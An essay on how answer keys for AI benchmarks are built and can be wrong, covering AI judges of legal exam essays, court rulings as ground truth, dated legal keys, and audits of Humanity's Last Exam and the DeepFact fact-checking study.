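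The AI judges mostly leaned towards B and C, and none consistently marked as A did. Of the 26, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three essays, which the researchers count as siding with B and C. Three fell in between, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33 but gave one essay 5.5. The threshold of 5 is generous, given that B and C gave between 6 and 8, and the three closely studied judges mostly took a middle position, calling the reasoning acceptable. Still, 16 of the 26 averaged between 6 and 8, and those leaning towards the majority included large and small models from many companies.

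### Where the agreement came from

The researchers repeated the test with the three closely studied AI judges but withheld some of the documents. Across all 15 essays, the judges' agreement (alpha) was 0.77 with all the documents, 0.57 without the grading rule and 0.47 without the official answer. Much of their agreement therefore came from the documents, just as much of the agreement in the study by Song and colleagues came from a shared rubric. The examiners had their documents throughout, so the test does not show how much their grading depended on them.

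High agreement suggests that graders share something, such as a written rule or an official answer. The contracts professors may have shared a casebook or a preference for fuller explanations. Whether agreement is evidence of correctness depends on which of these produced it.

Measured agreement also depends on who sits on the panel. The three examiners' alpha across all 15 essays was 0.36, but for B and C alone it was 0.76. If the researchers had recruited only those two, they could have reported strong professional agreement without learning that an equally qualified colleague read the rule differently. These numbers are uncertain because there were so few essays, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Where the examiners disagreed is more certain than how much, since the alpha for all three rises to 0.73 when the three disputed essays are left out.

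Identical marks can reflect opposite verdicts on an essay's conclusion. Examiner B and Claude both gave 4 to one of the partnership essays, but B commented that the candidate had failed to reach the correct conclusion, while Claude accepted the conclusion and found the reasoning weak. The bands for those two verdicts overlap at 4, so the marks count as perfect agreement when alpha is calculated. Examiner A gave the same essay 0 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, yet it was one of the ten essays on which, according to the paper, all the graders converged.

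Examiner A and all three AI judges describe the first disputed essay as relying on Section 1023, the general rule to which 1023/1 is an exception. But in the paper's translation, which is supposed to preserve the essay's citations, the candidate names only Section 66, on a company's purposes. The graders may have meant that the candidate used the substance of Section 1023, but the dispute over this essay was about whether the candidate had named another section.

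### Choosing an AI judge by its match with experts

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a small panel of experts to select an AI judge, which then grades the remaining answers. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models on practical legal work, three legal experts graded a sample of responses. The paper calls their grades "a rigorous ground truth", though they were the experts' opinions. The researchers compared three AI judges and chose Gemini 3.0 Pro, whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores. Salinas and colleagues checked the model Llama-4 Maverick against the majority of their professors and found that it matched that majority about as often as the most typical professor did. They then used it to decide 42,652 further comparisons involving newer models.

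Akarajaradwong and colleagues object that this procedure filters out minority readings. If two of three examiners agree, an AI judge that marked like the third would match the panel poorly and not be selected. Averaging the panel's marks can also produce a position that no examiner held. The three disputed essays averaged 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, yet no examiner gave any of them a mark between 2 and 6, so an AI judge could match the averages almost perfectly without agreeing with any examiner.

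Siding with the experts also doesn't show that an AI judge knows the law. Eight of the 26 judges had also sat the mock examination, and the researchers mixed their essays with those of 42 human candidates without telling the examiners. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30, the lowest of the eight. As a judge, it leaned more strongly towards B and C, relative to A, than any of the other seven. A plausible explanation is that a model given the official answer can recognise a correct conclusion it could not have reached alone. Eight models are too few to establish a general pattern, but Grok's results show that a model can side with the experts as a judge and still do poorly on the examination.

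Guha's *LegalBench2*, a benchmark introduced in 2026, treats disagreement between lawyers as part of what it measures. Guha describes the quality of legal work as a matter of degree on which experts may reasonably differ. Several expert attorneys compare pairs of responses in areas from litigation to arbitration, and their comparisons produce a ranking. Guha also proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would preserve a view like examiner A's that an average would hide.

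According to the LegalBench V2 website, the benchmark tests AI judges by giving them a task and two responses and having them pick the one an expert attorney would prefer. One example involves two summaries of a court opinion, written for a litigator. The weaker summary reports the court's holding accurately, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history, and it omits the limits the court placed on its reasoning. A grader who checked only whether the holding was reported correctly would miss these flaws, so the attorneys' preferences add useful information here. But if both summaries had misreported the holding, the attorneys would still have ranked one above the other, and an AI judge that reproduced their ranking would have earned full credit.

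## Court rulings as the correct answer to a legal question

A court ruling looks like a firmer reference standard than attorneys' preferences between two answers, because a court can decide the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used rulings as the standard in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They selected 500 US federal appeals court cases, which are usually heard by panels of three judges, and included only those in which one judge had dissented. An AI model condensed each case into about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. The question was always which party should win, and the paper defines the "groundtruth" as the party that won in court.

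GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each answered every question 20 times. The researchers kept each question's wording identical and set the models' randomness as low as possible.

### Self-consistency, agreement and match with the court

The first of three measurements from these answers is how consistent each model was with itself. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The paired answers differed in the weight given to the same arguments, for instance on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary.

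The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of calls. GPT-4o chose the party that had won in court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%.

Because there are only two possible winners, the earlier formula for two graders (average error = s + d/2) also works for two models, where s is the share of calls on which both chose the losing party and d is the share on which they disagreed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 disagreed on 20.8% of calls and missed the court's result on an average of 46.6%, so both chose the losing party on 46.6 − 10.4 = 36.2% of calls.

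| Pair of models | Agreed | Both chose the court's winner | Both chose the loser | Match with the court when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 79% | 43% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 72% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 70% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

GPT-4o matched the court's ruling 54% of the time on its own, and also 54% of the time when Claude 3.5 agreed with it. A reader could therefore learn practically nothing about how the court had ruled from the two models' agreement.

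Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin would be right if the 10,000 calls to each model were independent, but they were 20 repeats of 500 questions, and Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of them. With 500 questions the margin is closer to four points, so none of the three models' results is reliably different from chance.

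The paper suggests that the models may have erred together because the summaries favoured one side of each question, or because the models learned from similar material. The researchers told the summarising model to present both sides' arguments with equal strength. If the winner's case had been stronger in court, the summary would have hidden part of the reason for the ruling from the models, whereas the judges had the full briefs and record.

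### Newer models

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups newer than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 15 split decisions, five from the same 500 and the rest from England and Wales and from Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal question, the large commercial models gave their usual answer in 89% to 97% of trials. When the researchers added arguments written by other AI models, swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for those large models, and in 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

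The models' agreement with the courts does not appear to have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favoured one party across many different pairs of arguments in 13 of the 15 cases, and in six of those 13 it favoured the real winner. GPT-5.1 favoured the real winner in five of the 11 cases where it had a clear preference, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in six of 12. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Suttle and Lillis do not treat these figures as error rates because they think hard legal questions have no ground truth.

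Two models can also each be very consistent and still disagree with each other. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, asked five AI systems whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

Newer models do much better when the experiment sets the right answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A driver has injured his passenger, and her pain, disfigurement and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South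 Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the answer key takes to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both matched the answer key in all 200 runs, while the judges matched it 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched it 50% of the time. It did so every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule.

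But Posner and Saran doubt the South Dakota half of the answer key. South Dakota's standard lists several things for a judge to consider, including where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. According to an official comment on the standard, the shared home state is only "likely" to be the right choice. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all been there, and Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it applied Wyoming's clear rule correctly, but only that it interpreted South Dakota's open standard as the experimenters did.

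### What a ruling settles

Three things can look like "the law" on a question. The first is the text of the statute, which is the same for the majority and the dissenter on a panel. The second is the binding decision, which ends the dispute and which certain other courts must follow. The third is the best reading of the law, meaning the interpretation with the strongest support in the text, earlier cases and legal principle. A 2–1 appeals ruling settles who won and generally binds later panels of the same court, but it is only fairly weak evidence of the best reading, since one of the three judges rejected it.

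The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a final decision from a correct one in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a game whose players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. To end their arguments, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer is still supposed to apply the same rule, so a player who disputes a ruling may be right even though the ruling stands. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. He thought courts were like the scorer in the first game, whose rulings are final but can be wrong.

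A war crimes case described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) fits his account well. In 2013 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his aid towards crimes. In 2014 the same chamber held in another case that the law did not require specific direction. Perišić's acquittal remained final even though it was mistaken by the chamber's later view of the law, so an answer key that relied on it would have the correct verdict but the wrong rule.

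Hart also thought that legal rules don't settle every case. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may not clearly cover a child's electric toy car. He argued that in unclear cases judges have to choose, and that there is no correct answer until they do. Ronald Dworkin disagreed in the essay "Hard Cases" (1975). He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited skill and time, who looks for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. Dworkin argued that the party those principles favour has a right to win, even if no human judge can prove it. He thought it unfair for judges to make new law in hard cases, because the loser would be punished for breaking a duty that did not exist at the time. Hart replied in a postscript, published after his death, that in a hard case there was no settled law on which the loser could have relied.

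On Dworkin's view, the 500 split decisions have right answers, but who won is only fallible evidence of what they are. On Hart's view, some of the cases had no right answer before the court ruled, so a model that sided with the loser in those cases had not misread the law. On either view, GPT-4o's 54% measures how well it predicts the decision of two judges out of three, not how accurate it is about the law. That measure is still useful to a client considering an appeal.

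Being able to predict rulings also doesn't give a model the authority to make them. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Another option is to score the argument instead of the outcome. In *LEGALSCOPE*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 138 legal issues from 56 Chinese judgments and had models argue both for and against the court's treatment of each. They scored models on whether they cited relevant law, kept to the facts and instructions, and reached a conclusion that followed logically. This avoids treating the ruling as the only right answer, but reliable graders are again hard to find. An AI judge's scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.91 on exam questions that came with a reference answer, but at only 0.31 on the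 arguments about real cases.

### Central Bank of Denver

Sometimes a higher court rejects an answer that the lower courts had agreed on. In 1988 a public authority in Colorado Springs issued bonds secured by land, with Central Bank of Denver as trustee. The bank had been warned that the land might be worth less than the bond terms required, but it agreed to delay an independent valuation until after the bonds had gone on sale. The authority later defaulted. Investors sued several parties for fraud and the bank for aiding and abetting it.

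The plaintiffs relied on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits the use of "any manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with buying or selling securities. The section does not mention people who help someone else commit fraud, but according to Justice John Paul Stevens, all 11 federal appeals courts that had considered the question had allowed investors to sue them. The bank had assumed that such lawsuits were possible and disputed only whether it met the conditions. The Supreme Court itself raised the question of whether the law allowed them, and on 19 April 1994 it ruled five to four that Section 10(b) does not allow private investors to sue for aiding and abetting.

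One interpretation is that the appeals courts had agreed on an error. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, started from the text, which Congress had not changed, and pointed out that Congress had written liability for aiding and abetting into other laws when it wanted to. The 11 courts also had not reached their views independently. Later courts had built on a 1966 decision by a federal trial court in Indiana, which borrowed aiding-and-abetting liability from the general law on wrongful injury. US legal doctrine also supports this interpretation. A week after the ruling, Stevens wrote for the Court in *Rivers v. Roadway Express* that when the Court interprets a statute, it explains what the statute "has meant continuously since the date when the statute became law".

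The other view is that the Supreme Court changed the law. For more than two decades, courts had allowed these lawsuits, and banks and accountants had to plan for them. Stevens, dissenting in *Central Bank*, argued that the Court should respect such a settled interpretation and leave any change to Congress. If a rule that courts consistently enforce counts as law, then investors had a right to sue until April 1994.

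The two interpretations lead to different answer keys, but only for one kind of question.

| Question | If the courts had agreed on an error | If the ruling changed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Did Section 10(b) let investors sue those who aided a fraud in March 1994? | No | Yes |
| Would the federal appeals court for Colorado have allowed the lawsuit in March 1994? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Section 10(b) let investors sue those who aided a fraud in May 1994? | No | No |

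If a benchmark published in March 1994 had asked the question in the top row, the answer in its key would almost certainly have been "yes". An AI system that answered "no" because the text does not mention aiding would have been marked wrong then, but right two months later. Anyone who thinks the earlier "yes" was an error would have to conclude that 11 appeals courts had been wrong all along. The question in the middle row avoids this dispute because it names a court and a date, so its answer remains "yes" whatever the Supreme Court did afterwards.

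Someone who finds Stevens's dissent more convincing can believe that the best reading of Section 10(b) still allows these lawsuits. But a lawyer advising an investor in May 1994 would have had to say the claim would fail. Whoever writes an answer key therefore has to specify whether it records the binding decision or somebody's view of the best reading.

### Which date, and whose law

An answer key may need to record more than one date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 51,956 Chinese court judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Chinese courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, so a court deciding a case in 2023 may have to apply an older statute to a guarantee from 2016. Nine models scored above 70% on cases governed by the new code and below 25% on cases governed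 by the older statutes, even though they scored at least 88% when asked which version a provision came from. Their most common mistake was to apply the new code to a case governed by an older statute, and an answer key based only on current law would have marked it correct.

Court rulings, by contrast, can apply to events that came before them. The 1994 ruling in *Central Bank* applied to what the bank had done in 1988. Someone writing an answer key therefore needs the date of the events, to pick the right version of a statute, and the date as of which the answer should state the law, to know which rulings had been made by then.

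The car accident case shows how an answer key can become outdated. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019. In 2025 Posner and Saran gave the AI model the original case file and asked whether Kansas had a cap. It answered yes every time, which matched the file but was no longer the law. A key that gave the passenger's award under Kansas law as $250,000 would be outdated for the same reason.

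For *LegalBench.PT*, a test on Portuguese law, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) removed questions that cited specific articles by number, partly because articles change and some of the questions had no date. Adding dates would have taken more work, but it would have kept questions about the current wording of the law, which lawyers often need to answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) includes a criminal law question about when the legal protection of life begins. None of the 15 models matched the answer key, and the paper lists the topic as contested doctrine. The key can cite a decision if a Colombian court has settled the point, but otherwise it may only record which side its writers took.

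### CrossLex and the contents of a legal answer key

Agreement between models can still help build an answer key if someone then checks the answers against the law. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 6,149 questions on the laws of China, California and Germany. Many of the questions cover the legal consequences of the same events in each place. If a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, for example, a key with a single answer for all three places would be wrong in at least one. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany the contract may need a legal representative's consent, beforehand or afterwards.

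The researchers had an AI model write questions from official legal sources. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro then had to answer each question without seeing the proposed answer and cite the law they relied on. A question passed only if all three gave the same answer and their citations were consistent with the official sources. Two legally trained reviewers independently checked each remaining question, and the team settled their disagreements by going back to the official sources. The team used agreement between models only to select questions for review, not to determine the correct answers.

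If one of the three models gets a difficult question wrong, this filter may keep the question from reaching a reviewer, even if the proposed answer is right. The remaining questions will tend to be easy for similar models. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100% on questions about a single jurisdiction. When the models had to match a set of conclusions to the three jurisdictions, those scores fell to 43.7% and 40.5%. The paper does not report how many unanimous answers the reviewers rejected, which would show how far the models' agreement could be trusted.

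Correct answers often came with poor citations. On the questions about a single jurisdiction, GPT-5.6's citations scored only 60 out of 100 for matching the legal sources in the key. Scoring against a key without sources would not have revealed this weakness. CrossLex lists the jurisdiction and supporting law for each answer, but not the date on which the answer was correct. If California changed its rules on contracts with minors, nothing in an entry would show that it might be out of date.

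A legal answer key therefore needs to record at least the jurisdiction, the date and the authority, meaning the statute or decision that makes the answer correct. Here is how *Central Bank* and the Kansas cap would look in such a key:

| Question | Jurisdiction | Law as of | Authority | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can investors sue those who aided a fraud under Section 10(b)? | US federal courts in Colorado | March 1994 | Appeals court precedent | Yes |
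| Can investors sue those who aided a fraud under Section 10(b)? | United States | May 1994 | Supreme Court, *Central Bank* | No |
| Can the federal securities regulator sue those who knowingly aided a fraud? | United States | January 1996 | Act of Congress, 1995 | Yes |
| Is there a cap on damages for pain and suffering after a car accident? | Kansas | 2018 | State statute | Yes |
| Is there a cap on damages for pain and suffering after a car accident? | Kansas | 2020 | Kansas Supreme Court, 2019 | No |

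The key has an entry for the regulator because Congress responded to *Central Bank* by giving the regulator, but not private investors, the power to bring these cases. When a court overrules a decision or a legislature amends a statute, whoever maintains the key can search for the entries that cite it and recheck them. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) suggests that leaving this search to an AI model would be risky. The models in that study could recognize that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one, but they got the order of cases wrong when answering open-ended questions about which decision had overruled which.

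## Expert-approved answer keys that audits found wrong

Answers in a legal key can cite a statute or ruling that anyone can look up, but answers in the hardest science tests for AI models often rest only on the judgment of the specialist who wrote the question and the few colleagues who approved it. The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. Mathematics is the largest group, at 41% of the 2,500 published questions. One of the others is about the number of tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail.

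### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

Each contributor supplied a question, a short answer and a written solution. Several AI models then tried the question, which went forward only if they failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' account in Nature, reports more than 70,000 attempts at this stage and about 13,000 questions that got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. The organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set from the roughly 6,000 questions that remained. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

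Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, according to the preprint of the same name that introduced the test (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Many questions that need graduate training take longer than that to verify. A reviewer could therefore approve a question because it was clear, hard and plausible, without having worked out the answer.

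### A check against the literature, and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that one of FutureHouse's agents and independent specialists checked 321 questions. Published research supported about half of the official answers and directly contradicted about 30% (FutureHouse's own figure was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points). The rest depended on interpretation.

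A written rule settles one of the clearer conflicts. The question asks how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. The question's contributor cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, and that an ampoule must be used immediately.

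Another question asks what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating. The official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found papers about related insects feeding on nectar, but none about snakeflies doing so. FutureHouse may have missed a published record, so this is weaker evidence against the key than the pharmacy rule.

Phan and colleagues responded by revising their preprint and reporting reviews of their own. The two sides' figures look like rival estimates of one error rate, but they measure different things:

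| Figure | Questions covered | What counts against an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published literature contradicts it |
| 15.4% | The exam as a whole | Expert reviewers disagree |
| About 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert reviewers disagree |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert dissents |

FutureHouse measured conflict with published evidence, while the organisers measured disagreement among experts. An expert who hasn't seen the contradicting paper may accept a wrong official answer, so expert review can miss errors that the literature exposes. An expert may also reject an answer that the literature supports. The amount of disagreement gives a minimum for the experts' errors, but it leaves out mistakes they all accept, and some experts disagree on principle rather than by mistake. Papers can also be wrong or out of date,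 so FutureHouse's 29% is not an exact count of wrong answers. But anyone who doubts one of its verdicts can check whether the paper conflicts with the answer key.

Phan and colleagues also argue that their rates are in line with those of other expert-level tests. That may be so, but the answer keys for those tests may have the same problem.

The increase from 18% to 25% comes entirely from the counting rule. Suppose three experts review every answer, and each mistakenly objects to 5% of the correct answers and notices a third of the wrong ones. If one objection is enough to flag an answer, they will flag 70% of the wrong answers but also 14% of the correct ones. If two objections are required, they will flag fewer than 1% of the correct answers but only 26% of the wrong ones. An audit can therefore miss most of the errors in a poor key if it requires two objections, or make a good key look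 poor if it requires only one.

### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the way the exam rewarded questions that AI models got wrong. A model can fail a question because it is hard, but it will also fail if it gives the right answer and the key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail therefore raises the share of questions with wrong keys.

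Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong key. If the models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 855 of them and keeps 95. If the models match the wrong key on only 5% of the 50 faulty questions, the filter keeps an average of 47.5. A third of the 142.5 remaining questions then have a wrong key.

In general, if w is the share of wrong keys at the start, a is the models' accuracy on sound questions and m is how often they match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys in the surviving set is

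w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

The table keeps the contributors' error rate at 5% and changes only how good the models are.

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share of kept keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

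So equally careful contributors will produce a worse exam when they write it against better models. Human review can correct this, but in the example with 90% accuracy, reviewers would need to catch about nine in ten of the surviving wrong keys to get back to the original 5%. Reviewers who may stop after five minutes are unlikely to manage that.

The organisers' numbers allow a rough estimate of how strong the effect could have been. If the 70,000 attempts had all been separate questions and 5% had wrong keys, about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 26%, would have been faulty. But contributors could edit a question and try again, so the attempts were probably not all separate questions. Nobody knows what share of the keys were wrong at the start, either.

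The organisers had a good reason for the filter, since a test that models already pass cannot measure further progress. CrossLex, the legal test that kept only questions three models answered the same way, had the opposite problem: it lost hard questions. A test could keep hard questions with fewer errors by having a second specialist, without seeing the key, solve each question that passed the filter. For HLE, that would have meant paying for about 13,000 solutions.

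### What HLE-Verified changed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately, and AI models attempted every question eight times. Internal reviewers used the experts' judgments and the models' attempts to decide which items to keep unchanged. For items that seemed repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version.

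The team kept 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. It revised items for several reasons, so these counts do not show that almost three quarters of the exam was wrong. In one neurology question, the key attributed a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of certain eye muscles, to damage in the reticular formation. The oculomotor nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain, so the team corrected the answer. In a chemistry question, the molecular masses given in the question were wrong. Other items had a correct answer but a faulty written solution, which does not affect scores.

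At least one correction is open to argument. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what fraction of the drafted pieces is accepted if both models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right about the algorithm, but the original may well describe what a programmer would see on real hardware.

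Of the 1,832 items that the team revised or marked uncertain, about half had valid answers. The published scores allow a closer estimate, because a model's gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on the questions with a new wording or answer, multiplied by the share of the exam those questions make up. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points overall and 29.94 points on the changed questions, so that share is about 26%. The scores of four of the other six models listed give almost the same result, and those of the remaining two give 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the scored questions therefore had a change that could affect the score, compared with the 46% of items that the team revised. The share with a wrong answer was lower still, because some of these changes were only to the question, but the 689 uncertain items may include more wrong answers.

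Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the biology and medicine answers outside the kept set invalid. If that subject had the same share of kept items as the whole exam, about 28% of all its answers would be wrong. This is close to FutureHouse's figure, but the two groups of questions are not identical, and the assumption about kept items may be wrong.

*GAIA-Verified*, a corrected version of the GAIA test for AI assistants, shows the same difference between a defective item and a wrong answer. Its makers found 27 of 165 tasks defective. They could fix only nine by replacing a wrong answer, and they removed the other 18.

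Zhai and colleagues report that scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average. The table shows five of the models. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that 26% of the questions changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before and after | Changed questions, before and after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 19% → 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 20% → 50% | 46% |
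| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 14% → 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 8% → 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 8% → 43% | 24% |

Once repaired, the changed questions were easier than the unchanged ones, and much easier for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired questions correctly but only about 24% of the rest. The selection effect predicts this, since a fairly easy question can survive the filter if its key is wrong. Scores on the unchanged questions may also be lower because they include the uncertain ones, whose keys may be wrong. In addition, AI models suggested some of the repairs, so a few new answers may be ones that models tend to give, whether or not they are right. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it in particular, though this comparison would not reveal a bias towards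 AI models in general.

Wrong keys had also distorted calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The model had seemed more overconfident than it was because some of its confident, correct answers had been marked wrong.

### Planting errors to test the experts

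The audits of HLE compared one group's judgment with another's, or with the literature. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts against answers the researchers already knew. The experts, all PhD students who had published in the field as first authors, checked claims in research reports written by AI systems, where one sentence may combine evidence from several papers. The reports addressed research questions the experts had written themselves, and each expert picked the three reports they felt most confident checking.

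A quarter of the claims each expert received belonged to a hidden test set. To make false claims, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and introduced an error, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or crediting a finding to the wrong source. They modeled these errors on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study, and only had to confirm that each change made the claim wrong. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a specific statistic, and both a language model and a person checked that the source supported them. The set was a verified sample, a small set of items whose correct answers someone has established independently of the people being tested. When the researchers later revealed how they had made the claims, the experts confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

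Working without AI help, the experts correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Huang and colleagues point to how demanding the work is, since a single difficult claim can take hours to verify and attention fades over a long report. Carelessness is not an obvious explanation, because the experts knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

The experts' accuracy on ordinary claims could be well above 60.8%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, whereas only about 27% of the other claims in the test turned out to be unsupported. If all 56 of the experts' mistakes were planted errors they missed, and they spotted natural errors equally well, they would have been right on about 87% of claims in the usual mix. But they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, and a key with more than a quarter of the false claims marked as correct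 is a poor basis for testing fact-checkers.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues used the experts' labels as a first draft of an answer key and then let AI fact-checkers challenge it:

1. An AI agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. Where the agent's verdict differs from the key, the agent submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. An auditor, in this study the expert, compares the agent's evidence with the reasons behind the current entry and changes the entry if the agent's case is stronger.
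4. The researchers score the agent against the revised key.

This is a form of adjudication, in which a further review of the evidence settles the disagreement. Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The number of claims they worked on fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

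The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the agent. In the first round, they changed their minds on 32 of the 40 hidden claims where the agent was right and they were wrong, and held firm on 19 of the 23 where they were right and the agent was wrong. Comparing two arguments seems to be easier than finding all the evidence alone. No group of experts reviewed the claims again without an agent's help, so some of the improvement may have come just from taking a second look.

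On another 16 hidden claims, the expert and the agent were both wrong. If they give the same wrong verdict, there is no dispute, and the auditor won't review the claim unless a later agent gets it right.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a general account of the work, describes ground truth as something that changes through auditing. Saying that the answer key changes would be clearer, because whether a paper supports a claim does not depend on how many times the key has been audited. The researchers could tell that their key was improving only because the answers to the hidden claims stayed fixed.

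### How a correct revision can favour one model

Letting a model challenge the answer key can favor that model even if the auditor makes no mistakes. Suppose models A and B each judge 100 claims as true or false, and each gets 80 right. The key has ten wrong entries. Five match mistakes that only A made, and the other five match mistakes that only B made. Against this key, both models still score 80%.

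Now A challenges the key. A correctly challenges the five entries that match B's mistakes, and the auditor corrects them. A doesn't challenge the five that match A's own mistakes, because A agrees with them. The auditor rejects A's other challenges, which are wrong.

| Stage | Correct entries in the key | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any challenge | 90 | 80% | 80% |
| After A's challenges | 95 | 85% | 75% |
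| After B's challenges as well | 100 | 80% | 80% |

Every correction was right and the key improved, but two equally good models were ten points apart until B had its turn. An auditor's mistakes add to the advantage, because each wrong challenge the auditor accepts turns the challenger's error into a point. The experts made this mistake with four of 23 challenges in the first round.

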